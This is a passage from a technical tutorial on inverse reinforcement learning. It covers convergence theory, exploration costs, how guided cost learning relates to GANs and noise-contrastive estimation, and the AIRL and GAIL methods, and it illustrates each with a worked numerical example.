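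Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe this behaviour in general in *Of Moments and Matching*, where they study imitation as a game between a policy and a function that tells the policy apart from the expert. They note that, without entropy, the best policy shifts rapidly as the function changes. The average policy over all rounds is still close to an equilibrium, but it is inconvenient to use. Adding entropy makes it possible to extract a single policy.

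### Updating both a little at a time

Guided cost learning takes many weighted cost steps between controller updates, and it fails if the cost changes so much during those steps that a few trajectories carry nearly all the weight. A schedule that needs less computation updates the policy and the cost once per round, usually without weights. The relative sizes of the two steps then matter a great deal. In the field example, suppose we start with θ = 0 and a uniform policy. Each round first applies the earlier controller update with η = 9, so a route's new log-probability is 0.9 times its old one minus 0.1 times its current cost, plus a constant. We then update the cost with a gradient step computed from the policy's exact average mud, so there is no sampling noise.

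With a cost step of 1, θ climbs to 3.93 after six rounds, because the policy still crosses more mud than the expert and the gradient keeps raising θ. The policy then avoids mud too strongly, and θ falls to 0.57 after 28 rounds. The swings shrink, which they would not do without the entropy term, and θ eventually settles at 1.43. With a cost step of 0.01, θ rises smoothly to the same value but needs roughly 1,200 rounds to come within 0.01 of it. The oscillating run gets that close in fewer than 200, so slow cost updates are safer but not necessarily faster. The oscillating run's intermediate costs are badly wrong, however, and stopping it after six rounds would give a mud cost almost three times the final value.

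A recent application shows how practitioners limit such swings. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the preferences behind fraudulent payment sequences at Ant International, a payment company, and generate new sequences to train fraud detectors. Their reward is linear in features such as switching cards after a rejected payment. The training first makes the policy imitate recorded payments, so it starts close to the demonstrations. It then alternates between two steps:

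1. Compare the average features of real and generated sequences, and adjust the reward weights by the difference.
2. Hold the reward fixed, generate fresh sequences and improve the policy with an entropy bonus.

He and colleagues do not apply importance weights to the samples. Instead, they add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² and clip each reward weight to a fixed range. In the field, with the policy frozen at the original q, a penalty with λ = 0.1 would stop θ at 17 instead of letting it grow forever. Clipping would stop it sooner. Even with a fully optimised policy, though, the penalty would make θ settle too low, at 1.16 instead of 1.43. He and colleagues report that their sequences improve detectors more than sequences from competing generators do. This supports the claim that the policy is useful, but it is not evidence that the reward weights have converged to the right values.

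### Convergence theorems

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues prove that the game can be solved in a number of rounds polynomial in the episode length T and the desired accuracy, and only logarithmic in the number of states and actions. One player follows a no-regret rule, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and the other finds its best response in every round. The theorem covers finite state spaces and assumes that every possible policy is available. The bound doesn't include the work of computing each best response, which in the full-solve schedule is a complete policy search.

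Zeng and colleagues removed the inner policy search. Each round of their algorithm makes one policy update and one reward update, the latter from one expert trajectory and one new trajectory of the agent, without importance weights. The policy update uses soft Q-values, which estimate the future reward plus entropy that follows each action. In their proof, the error e_k in these values after round k satisfies

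e_k ≤ γ e_{k-1} + 2L_q ‖θ_k - θ_{k-1}‖

where γ is the discount factor and L_q bounds how fast the optimal values change with the reward parameters. Each policy update shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and each reward update adds some new error. If θ moves by at most Δ per round, the error eventually stays below about 2L_qΔ/(1 - γ), or 200 L_qΔ when γ is 0.99. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close to optimal.

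With a step size proportional to 1/√K, where K is the planned number of rounds, both the policy's distance from the optimum and the squared gradient of the likelihood shrink on average as K^(-1/2). The theorem assumes that the agent's distribution over states converges geometrically under every policy, that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly, and that the soft Q-values are exact. The algorithm reaches the global optimum when the reward is linear, but for nonlinear rewards the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The theorem does not cover networks with the common ReLU activation, because their gradients are discontinuous. Exact Q-values are also unrealistic outside small, known environments, and Zeng and colleagues replaced them in their robot simulations with estimates from a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

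Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, dropped the requirement of exact Q-values and allowed the reward to be a two-layer ReLU network. They analysed a nested schedule, which takes more Q-learning steps in each successive round, and a single-loop schedule, which takes one per round.

| Algorithm | Policy learning per round | Error after K rounds | Extra rounds to halve the error |
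|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | One exact update | K^(-1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Zhang and colleagues, nested | k + 2 learned steps | K^(-1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Zhang and colleagues, single-loop | One learned step | K^(-1/8) | 256 times as many |

The last two rows omit an error term that shrinks only as the network gets wider, with part of it shrinking as slowly as width^(-1/4). Zhang and colleagues' bounds do not show that the single loop is more efficient than the nested schedule, although they present it that way. The nested schedule takes about K²/2 Q-learning steps in K rounds. To reach an error of ε, both schedules need on the order of ε^(-8) Q-learning steps, but the nested one needs far fewer reward updates. These are upper bounds, so actual performance may differ.

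Zhang and colleagues' proof of global optimality relies on very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its parameters, and the objective becomes almost concave. The result therefore extends the linear case to networks that behave like linear models, and is less informative about the smaller networks used in practice. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used two layers of 64 units. With one expert trajectory, their single-loop algorithm scored higher than every comparison method on three of four simulated robots, though on one of those three the margin over the runner-up was well within the variation between runs.

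Another of their results requires a number of demonstrations that falls with the square of the reward network's width. This is hard to take literally, because it implies that a wide enough network would need hardly any data.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) extended the game to random rewards in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the whole distribution of total reward under the expert and the policy, not just the averages, and report an iteration complexity of O(ε^(-2)). They could not optimise the policy's part of the new objective directly, so they replaced it with a risk measure that, in their words, gives "a weaker form of optimality".

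The analyses by Zeng and Zhang both assume trajectories sampled from the newest policy. Their theorems therefore do not cover guided cost learning, which reuses old trajectories with estimated weights and has a controller based on local linear models.

### The cost of exploration

Theorems that count updates can also leave out how much experience the policy needs. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example in which the possible episodes form a tree and the expert always turns left. The learned reward is high at the expert's final position and, by mistake, at one other. To find and correct the mistake, the policy has to search the tree, which has about a million final positions if there are two actions and 20 steps.

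Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the usual methods cannot always avoid this. With A actions and T steps, they can need on the order of A^T interactions in the worst case to get within half the best possible reward of the expert. The paper proposed starting the learner in states from the demonstrations instead of always at the beginning. A learner that starts near the end of the expert's path only has to work out the last few steps.

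One of their algorithms works backwards through time and learns a separate policy for each step. The other picks a random time, places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that time, and learns a single policy. For finite sets of policies and rewards, each round of either algorithm needs at most about T³A²/ε² interactions, times a constant and a logarithmic factor, to reach an error of ε.

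This reduction comes with a weaker guarantee. Training from expert states doesn't fully prepare the learner for states it reaches through its own mistakes, so its total reward can fall short of the expert's by as much as εT². Swamy and colleagues proved that this worst case can occur. An approximate solution of the ordinary game has a shortfall proportional to εT. With four actions and 50 steps, keeping εT² to 5 requires an ε of 0.002, which makes T³A²/ε² equal to 5 × 10^11. This is far below 4^50, or about 10^30, but still impractical.

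To balance the two problems, they mixed starts from expert states with ordinary starts. On simulated locomotion and maze tasks, the mixed method found good policies faster than a strong adversarial baseline in four of five environments. An even mix worked better for locomotion, while starting only from expert states worked better in the mazes, where exploration is harder. Episodes that start midway produce only partial trajectories, so they collected complete ones separately to update the reward.

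Their analysis also implies that the learner doesn't need to find the best policy for the current reward in each round, which might be quite unlike the expert's policy. If a no-regret rule chooses the rewards and the learner does as well as the expert under each one, its policies will be good on average. The learner then avoids searching for behaviour that only a mistaken reward would favour.

Resetting to an arbitrary state is easy in most simulators but usually impossible on a real robot. An alternative is to copy the expert's transitions into the learner's store of past experience, so that the learner can learn the value of those states without having to reach them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) reports that this greatly speeds up learning on simulated robots. In a similar test in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,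 the policy reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps on four tasks. The evidence for this method is experimental so far, and the first paper lists a stronger theoretical foundation as future work.

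## Why guided cost learning is a form of adversarial training

Guided cost learning trains a cost and a policy against each other. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are used in image generation, similarly train a generator to produce data and a classifier to tell that data from real data. In 2016, Finn and colleagues proved that, with one change to the classifier, a GAN makes the same updates as a version of guided cost learning.

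### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the framework. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. A discriminator D receives an equal mixture of real and generated samples, and outputs the probability D(x) that a sample x is real. If the real data have distribution p and the generator's samples have distribution q, the discriminator minimises the standard loss for a two-way classifier:

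L_D = E_p[-log D(x)] + E_q[-log(1 - D(x))]

The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Each x contributes -p(x) log D(x) - q(x) log(1 - D(x)) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 - D(x)), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

In the field example, the demonstrations are the real data and the generator is the sampling policy, which takes the four routes with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then D* is 0.889 for route A, 0.333 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, and the loss is 0.730. If the policy reproduced the demonstrated shares exactly, D* would be ½ for every demonstrated route and the loss would be log 4, or 1.386. The discriminator's lowest possible loss is log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure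 related to the KL divergence. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the lowest loss reaches log 4 only if the generator matches the demonstrations exactly.

### Putting the cost inside the discriminator

An ordinary discriminator is a network that outputs D(x) directly. It doesn't need a formula for q, and image generators often don't have one. A policy does have one, because it gives the probability of each action. Finn and colleagues therefore inserted the known q(τ) into the formula for D* and used the maximum-entropy model in place of p:

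D_θ(τ) = [exp(-c_θ(τ))/Z] / [exp(-c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

Here Z is a trainable number, not a sum that the program calculates. Taking the log-odds gives

log D_θ(τ) - log(1 - D_θ(τ)) = -c_θ(τ) - log q(τ) - log Z

This is a logistic classifier with -log q(τ) added to its input and -log Z as its bias. (If the dynamics are random and the model contains the same factor F(τ) as q(τ), the factor cancels from the fraction, as it did from the importance weights.)

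For the four routes at θ = 1, with Z set to the true value of 1.553, the outputs are as follows.

| Route | Model probability | q | D_θ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.644 | 0.1 | 0.866 | 1.86 |
| B | 0.237 | 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.087 | 0.3 | 0.225 | -1.24 |
| D | 0.032 | 0.4 | 0.074 | -2.52 |

The new form also gives the network a target that stays the same however the policy changes. The discriminator is optimal when exp(-c_θ(τ))/Z equals p(τ). The best ordinary discriminator depends on the generator, so D* for route A would fall from 0.889 to 0.5 if the policy came to match the demonstrations.

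### The three steps of the proof

The proof compares this discriminator with guided cost learning when half of the samples are demonstrations and half come from the policy. Call this mixture μ. Its importance weights require the density of the demonstrations, which is unknown, so the current model stands in for it:

μ̃(τ) = ½ exp(-c_θ(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)

The proof starts with Z. Substituting D_θ into the discriminator's loss gives

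L_D = E_p[c_θ(τ)] + log Z + 2E_μ[log μ̃(τ)] - E_q[log q(τ)] + log 4

Only the terms log Z and 2E_μ[log μ̃(τ)] depend on Z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(-c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)]

This is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function Z, computed as the average weight over the mixture. Because μ̃ also contains Z, the program has to solve for Z, which it can do by gradient descent. The condition also means that the classifier's outputs must average ½ over the mixture, because half of the trajectories are demonstrations.

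The next step concerns the cost. At this value of Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss is

dL_D/dθ = E_p[dc_θ/dθ] - (1/Z) E_μ[(exp(-c_θ)/μ̃) dc_θ/dθ]

The loss in guided cost learning is E_p[c_θ] + log E_μ[exp(-c_θ)/μ̃]. If we differentiate it with the weights' denominator μ̃ held constant, we get the gradient of the discriminator's loss, but with E_μ[exp(-c_θ)/μ̃] in place of Z. We showed in the previous step that these two quantities are equal, so the gradients are equal too.

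The last step concerns the policy. The original GAN paper had the generator minimise E_q[log(1 - D)], and a common alternative is to minimise E_q[-log D]. Finn and colleagues added the two:

E_q[log(1 - D_θ) - log D_θ] = E_q[c_θ(τ)] - H(q) + log Z

This loss is log Z plus the controller's objective in guided cost learning, which is expected cost minus entropy. Z is part of the discriminator, so log Z stays constant while the policy changes. In the field at θ = 1, with the true Z, the loss is 1.160, which equals the KL divergence from the sampling policy to the model.

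In reinforcement learning terms, the log-odds in the table are the policy's reward for each trajectory. The reward is 1.86 for route A and -2.52 for route D, so the policy learns to take A more often. As it does, -log q falls for A and the reward shrinks. When the policy matches the model, every reward is zero.

Adding the two losses also avoids a weak training signal. The slope of log(1 - D) with respect to the log-odds is -D, and the slope of -log D is -(1 - D), so their sum has a slope of -1 everywhere. With the original loss alone, the slope for route D would be only -0.074, even though the policy should avoid this route most. Gleave and Toyer add that the two losses have the same fixed point, which makes combining them reasonable.

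### What the equality requires

Each step of the argument depends on conditions that an implementation may not meet. The discriminator uses the generator's density q(τ), so the result doesn't cover generators whose density can't be computed. It also doesn't apply directly to GAIL, whose discriminator omits the policy's density, so the cost can't be separated from the rest of the discriminator's output.

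Z also has to be at its optimum for the two gradients to match. For θ = 1 and the original sampling policy, the optimal Z is 1.936, and both gradients are -0.070. If Z were 1.553 instead, the discriminator's gradient would be -0.132 and guided cost learning's would be -0.107. In practice, Z and θ change together, so the gradients agree only approximately.

Treating μ̃ as a constant matters even more. If a program differentiated guided cost learning's loss through μ̃ and held only Z fixed, the gradient at θ = 1 would be +0.034, and gradient descent would move θ in the wrong direction.

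The proof uses exact averages, but training estimates them from finite batches. If the sampled batch is D, D, C, B, C and each route has its own cost, route A appears only among the demonstrations. The discriminator's loss can't fall below zero, unlike the sampled loss in the earlier example, but A's cost still has no finite optimum.

### Why the gradient can be half as large

The optimal Z of 1.936 is well above the true partition function of 1.553 because the weights are computed as if the demonstrations came from the current model. That model takes route A 64% of the time, but the expert takes it 80% of the time. The proof shows that the discriminator's gradient equals guided cost learning's estimated gradient when the model's density is used in place of the demonstrations' density. It does not show that either equals the exact likelihood gradient, which is -0.207.

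Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, had already calculated the size of the difference for a classifier whose fake samples come from a copy of its own current model, remade after every update. The classifier's expected gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. In the field, if the policy matches the model at θ = 1, the discriminator's gradient is -0.104. Half of the samples are demonstrations, so the estimate of the model's mud is the average of 0.3 and 0.507 instead of 0.507.

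Goodfellow points out that the learning rate can absorb the factor of ½. The solution also stays the same, because the gradient is still zero only at θ = 1.43. However, the discriminator's loss then can't be used to measure progress, because it is 1.386 whenever the policy matches the model, whether θ is 1 or 1.43.

If the policy stays fixed, training can converge to a different solution. With the original sampling policy, training θ and Z to convergence gives θ = 1.30 instead of 1.43. A model with a single parameter cannot reproduce the demonstrated shares of the four routes, so the stand-in density is never exact. A cost flexible enough to fit the demonstrations would remove this error at the optimum.

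### Stability

Finn and colleagues suggest that training may be much more stable because the optimal discriminator no longer depends on the generator. Their paper contains no experiments, so this is a conjecture. The match between the gradients also does not determine how large the steps should be or how often to alternate.

Goodfellow had warned about this problem for GANs in general. The original theory guarantees convergence if one can adjust the distributions directly, because the problem is then convex, but neural networks make it non-convex. Each generator update then reduces only a lower bound on the true objective, and may loosen the bound without reducing the objective. The generator and discriminator could therefore oscillate instead of converging. He suggested that this gap in the theory might explain why GANs fitted their data poorly, but he had not demonstrated that it did.

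### Noise-contrastive estimation

When the policy is held fixed, training the special discriminator is a form of noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 to fit models with intractable partition functions. Their method draws artificial data, called noise, from a known distribution and trains a logistic classifier to separate it from the real data. The classifier contains the unnormalised model, the known noise density and a free constant in place of the partition function.

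*f-GAN* (2016) describes noise-contrastive estimation as a special case of a GAN in which the generator never changes. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that noise-contrastive estimation learns a density model inside the discriminator, while a GAN learns the generator. Guided cost learning produces both, since the cost is in the discriminator and the policy is the generator.

The choice of noise matters for the same reason as the choice of sampling policy. Goodfellow notes that a classifier can easily separate data from unstructured noise, so the model often learns little. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model and using it as the noise. Guided cost learning in effect does this repeatedly, moving the policy towards the current model after each round.

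The number of noise samples also affects the estimate. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) proposed noise-contrastive estimation as a more stable alternative to importance sampling, and showed that its gradient approaches the likelihood gradient as the ratio of noise samples to data grows. In the field, with the original policy fixed, θ rises from 1.30 to 1.40 if the classifier receives ten policy trajectories for every demonstration, and approaches 1.43 as that ratio increases further.

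In *Noise contrastive estimation*, Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018) compared the method with maximum likelihood using an importance-sampled partition function. If the data are fixed and the number m of artificial samples grows, both estimates approach the maximum-likelihood value with errors of order 1/√m. The difference between them shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m. If the numbers of data points and artificial samples grow in proportion and the samples are independent, noise-contrastive estimation always has the smaller variance in the limit.

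This is a reason to use the classifier's loss even when importance weights are available. But the variance result assumes that the model can represent the data exactly and that the noise distribution does not depend on the data. Guided cost learning violates the second assumption because its policy learns from a cost fitted to the demonstrations.

Goodfellow also proved that no discriminator can make a GAN's generator follow the likelihood gradient within the usual game. Each sample would have to contribute -p/q to the generator's loss. In the field the ratios p/q are 8, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, so an estimate would depend mostly on route A, which the policy takes one time in ten. His result doesn't contradict the equivalence, because in guided cost learning the cost model maximises the likelihood and the policy has a different objective.

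### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives each data point x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(-E(x)), so likely points have low energy. The maximum-entropy model is an energy-based model in which the data points are trajectories and the energy is their cost. Training such a model requires samples from it, usually drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which changes a sample by many small random steps. This method can take a very long time to move between two groups of likely points if the points between them are unlikely.

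*Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (Kim and Bengio, 2016) replaced the Markov chain with a generator network that turns noise into a sample in one pass. The generator learns to minimise expected energy minus entropy, which is also the policy's objective in guided cost learning. Kim and Bengio could not compute the generator's density, so they used its samples without importance weights and could only approximate the entropy term.

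They also viewed the energy as a classifier, with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) that x is real. The gradient of the classifier's loss weights each sample by the probability of misclassifying it. If the classifier can barely tell real from generated samples, these weights are all close to ½, and the gradient is proportional to the unweighted estimate of the likelihood gradient. The correspondence between the two gradients is therefore approximate and holds best near the end of training.

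Finn and colleagues observe that Kim and Bengio's estimate of the partition function is biased until the generator samples correctly from the model. They say their own estimate is unbiased for any generator, which is true if the density of the real data is known and the samples cover every possibility. If the current model is used in place of that density, the estimate is unbiased only when the model fits the data. The weights still help considerably when the policy is poor. With the original policy fixed, the weighted classifier gives θ = 1.30, while the unweighted updates make θ grow without limit.

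The energy view also explains why one might train a policy adversarially even when its density is known. Behavioural cloning, which maximises the probability that the policy gives the demonstrations, would be simpler. But if the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, as in the earlier example, a policy limited to a single Gaussian would centre its path on the obstacle. If a flexible cost represents both sides and the policy minimises its KL divergence from the resulting model, the policy can keep to one side. It leaves out half of the demonstrated behaviour but avoids the obstacle. Finn and colleagues argue that this trade-off is often worthwhile, since a flexible energy function is usually easier to design than an equally flexible policy.

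### When the discriminator keeps a usable energy

An ordinary discriminator is of little use as a cost function after training, as Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the generator already matches the data but the discriminator still scores some samples higher than others, the generator shifts towards the higher-scoring samples and no longer matches the data. The system can only reach equilibrium if the discriminator gives every real sample the same score.

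They avoided this by giving the generator another objective that can balance the discriminator's preferences. In their game, the generator q minimises, and the cost c maximises,

E_q[c(x)] - E_p[c(x)] + K(q)

where K is a convex function of the generator's distribution. At equilibrium, q equals the data distribution p, and for every x that occurs in the data

c(x) = -∂K/∂q(x) + constant, evaluated at q = p

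If K is the negative entropy, this is the game from the previous section with its sign reversed, and the cost is -log p(x) plus a constant. Other choices of K give other costs. The table shows the result for the demonstrated shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, if each route has its own adjustable cost and route A's cost is zero.

| K | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 or more |
| Half the sum of squared probabilities | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 or more |
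| Negative entropy | 2.08 | 2.08 | Infinite |

The cost learned from the same demonstrations therefore depends on the bonus the policy gets for spreading its choices. Only the negative entropy gives the cost of the maximum-entropy model. No demonstration took route D, so the data can at most set a lower limit on a finite cost for it.

Dai and colleagues also show that adding K to the original GAN loss doesn't produce both a generator that matches the data and an informative discriminator. Finn and colleagues' version achieves both because the discriminator's log-odds include -log q, which the combined generator loss turns into an entropy bonus.

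### Refinements and criticism from 2025 and 2026

The identity between classifiers and density models is also used outside inverse reinforcement learning. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) applies it to image generation, using a generative model with a computable likelihood as the discriminator. The paper treats the discriminator's usual training loss and noise-contrastive estimation as the same thing.

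*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) analyses a logistic discriminator whose inputs are trajectory features, their squares and their pairwise products. This discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of these quantities agree between the two sets of trajectories, so chance-level performance does not prove that the full distributions match. In the field example, a logistic discriminator given only the number of muddy cells could not separate the demonstrations from the fitted model at θ = 1.43, because both average 0.3. It could separate them if it were also given the square of that number, which averages 0.50 in one and 0.45 in the other. The paper adds that its KL penalty further weakens the interpretation of the discriminator as a density ratio.

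The partition function matters even more when a learner has to choose between several possible rewards. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* infers an expert's goal from one demonstration, and proves that an earlier method that omitted the partition function systematically misidentifies the expert's policy. In the four-route example, exp(-c) for route A is 1 under both θ = 0 and θ = 1, so a single trip along that route seems to provide no evidence either way. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.644 respectively, which favour θ = 1.

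Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, criticise the equivalence itself, writing that Finn and colleagues solved only a "myopic" version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. If "myopic" means that the method ignores later consequences, it describes the deterministic case poorly, because the cost of a trajectory there includes everything that follows from an action. The objection is stronger for random dynamics, where the trajectory formula can favour gambles such as the risky shortcut.

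The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the equivalence but warns that optimising over whole trajectories has high variance. Gleave and Toyer also report that GAN-GCL, the GAN form of guided cost learning, performs poorly in practice. Long trajectories remain difficult despite the proof, because the log-odds still contain log q(τ), a sum over every step.

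## Comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories

GAN-GCL's discriminator takes a whole trajectory as input and outputs one probability, so each episode provides a single training example, however long it is. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a trajectory discriminator has 50 examples of expert behaviour, while a single-step discriminator has 50,000. Neighbouring steps are similar, so the gain is less than a thousandfold, but a neural network can easily memorise 50 examples. A single label for a whole trajectory also does not show which steps differed from the expert's.

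A second difficulty is that log q(τ) adds noise to the log-odds. Suppose a policy draws each action from a normal distribution over eight numbers, such as the torques of eight joints. The log-density of one action then has a standard deviation of 2, and the sum over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of 63. Log-odds of 63 mean near certainty, so unless the learned cost tracks this variation closely, the discriminator's output for a trajectory depends mostly on chance.

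### The first test of GAN-GCL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments with GAN-GCL. They trained an expert on the true reward of each task, recorded 50 demonstrations and hid the reward from the learners. They compared GAN-GCL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and their own adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which both classify single steps. All three methods used the same number of samples and trained their policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The scores are averages over five runs.

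| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | -261.5 | 460.6 | -10.6 | -670.7 |
| GAIL | -226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | -204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | -179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Pendulum, the simplest task, GAN-GCL covered 83% of the gap between a random policy's score and the expert's. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it covered 35%, compared with 89% for GAIL and 82% for AIRL. On Swimmer, it was hardly better than a random policy. Fu and colleagues attribute these results to the trajectory discriminator, which overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

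This is strong evidence against GAN-GCL as they implemented it, but they did not test the original guided cost learning, with its importance weights and locally fitted controllers. Guided cost learning scored about as well as GAIL and AIRL when Ghanem and colleagues gave all three the same sampler. A good sampler may therefore make up for much of the weakness of scoring whole trajectories.

### AIRL's discriminator

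The basic version of AIRL keeps the structure of GAN-GCL's discriminator but replaces the probability of a trajectory with the probability of a single action:

D_θ(s, a) = exp f_θ(s, a) / [exp f_θ(s, a) + π(a|s)]

Here f_θ is a learned function that takes the place of the negative cost. The formula needs no separate Z because f_θ can absorb any constant. The policy's reward for a step is the log-odds:

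log D_θ(s, a) - log(1 - D_θ(s, a)) = f_θ(s, a) - log π(a|s)

Over an episode, the expected total is the expected sum of f_θ plus the entropy of the policy's actions, as in guided cost learning. (Fu and colleagues print this reward with the opposite sign where they introduce GAN-GCL. That version would reward the policy for behaving unlike the expert, and their algorithm for AIRL uses the sign given here.)

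To see what f learns, let μ_E(s) and μ_π(s) be the shares of time that the expert and the policy spend in state s. The best discriminator for a fixed policy is again the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies. Solving for f gives

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[μ_E(s)/μ_π(s)]

where π_E is the expert's policy. If the learner spends ten times as much time in a state as the expert does, the second term lowers f by 2.3 for every action there, which discourages the learner from visiting it. Once the policy matches the expert, the second term is zero, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, and f equals log π_E(a|s).

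The optimal cost in GAN-GCL does not depend on the policy, whereas f* in AIRL changes whenever the policy's visits to states change. AIRL therefore lacks a fixed target, but it has more training examples and much less noise in each one.

### The soft advantage

If the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of its actions is the soft advantage of its reward. For deterministic dynamics, the definitions are

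Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Q(s, a) is the soft value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the soft value of the state. The soft advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the model's policy is π(a|s) = exp A(s, a).

With γ = 1, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), the partition function for the rest of the episode. The soft advantage is therefore

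A(s, a) = -c(s, a) + log Z(s′) - log Z(s)

Z(s′) is the unknown factor that made correct per-step importance weights hard to compute. AIRL learns it as part of f instead of computing it separately.

The field can be treated as two forks in a row. The first adds 0 or 2 muddy cells, and the second adds 0 or 1. At θ = 1, the soft advantages are -0.127 and -2.127 at the first fork and -0.313 and -1.313 at the second. Adding the values for the two clean branches gives -0.440, the log-probability of route A.

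The soft advantage can also assign a cost to a different step from the one that incurs it. In the earlier example, one of the two zero-cost opening moves committed the agent to three units of cost later. If the later moves are forced, f is -0.05 for the better opening, -3.05 for the worse one, and zero for the steps that incur the cost. This is harmless for copying the expert in the same environment, but it misrepresents what the expert dislikes. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" and developed a second version of AIRL to separate out the underlying reward.

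### What the proof assumes

Fu and colleagues also show that AIRL's discriminator follows the likelihood gradient, but only under a strong condition. Gleave and Toyer state this result for deterministic, undiscounted problems. If f_θ is already the soft advantage of some reward and the policy is optimal for that reward, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient. However, f_θ is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training. Gleave and Toyer conclude that the theorem helps explain why AIRL often works but does not prove that it converges. They add that practitioners routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems, which the theorem does not cover.

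The condition affects the result in the field example. Suppose f is -θ times the mud at each fork, and we re-optimise the policy after every update. For f to be a soft advantage, the terms exp f must add to 1 at every fork, but at θ = 1 they add to 1.135 at the first and 1.368 at the second. The discriminator's gradient is then -0.146, while half the likelihood gradient is -0.104, and θ settles at 1.53 instead of 1.43. If f also has an adjustable constant at each fork, it can become a soft advantage, and θ = 1.43 is a solution. A neural network can represent these constants, but it has to learn them while the policy keeps changing.

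### GAIL: keeping only the policy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a cost function if the goal is only to imitate the expert. Their analysis uses the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

A policy's expected cost is Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost under every cost function of states and actions. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits, because dividing ρ_π(s, a) by its sum over actions gives π(a|s).

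In the field, the demonstrations take the clean branch 90% of the time at each fork. A policy with the same occupancy measure takes the four routes with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, while the demonstrated shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The policy sometimes takes route D, which no demonstration did, and a discriminator for single steps cannot detect the difference. The difference matters little here, because a policy that sees only the current fork cannot take its previous choice into account. It would matter more if the expert remembered getting muddy at the first fork and took extra care at the second.

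Ho and Ermon then considered the whole process of fitting a cost by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a convex penalty ψ on the cost function, and optimising a policy for the result. They proved that the final policy minimises

ψ*(ρ_π - ρ_E) - H(π)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the mismatch between the two. The choice of penalty therefore determines the kind of imitation. Without a penalty, the policy must match ρ_E exactly. That is impractical with a finite set of demonstrations, because the policy could never take an action in a state unless the data contained that pair. Allowing only weighted sums of features as costs, with a limit on the size of the weights, leads back to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

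For GAIL, Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns ψ* into the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant. An ordinary classifier can estimate this divergence, so the method needs no explicit cost function. GAIL alternates two steps:

1. Run the policy, and train a discriminator to tell its steps from the expert's.
2. Improve the policy with TRPO, using the reward -log(1 - D(s, a)).

Here D is the probability that a step came from the expert. (In Ho and Ermon's paper it is the probability that the step came from the policy.)

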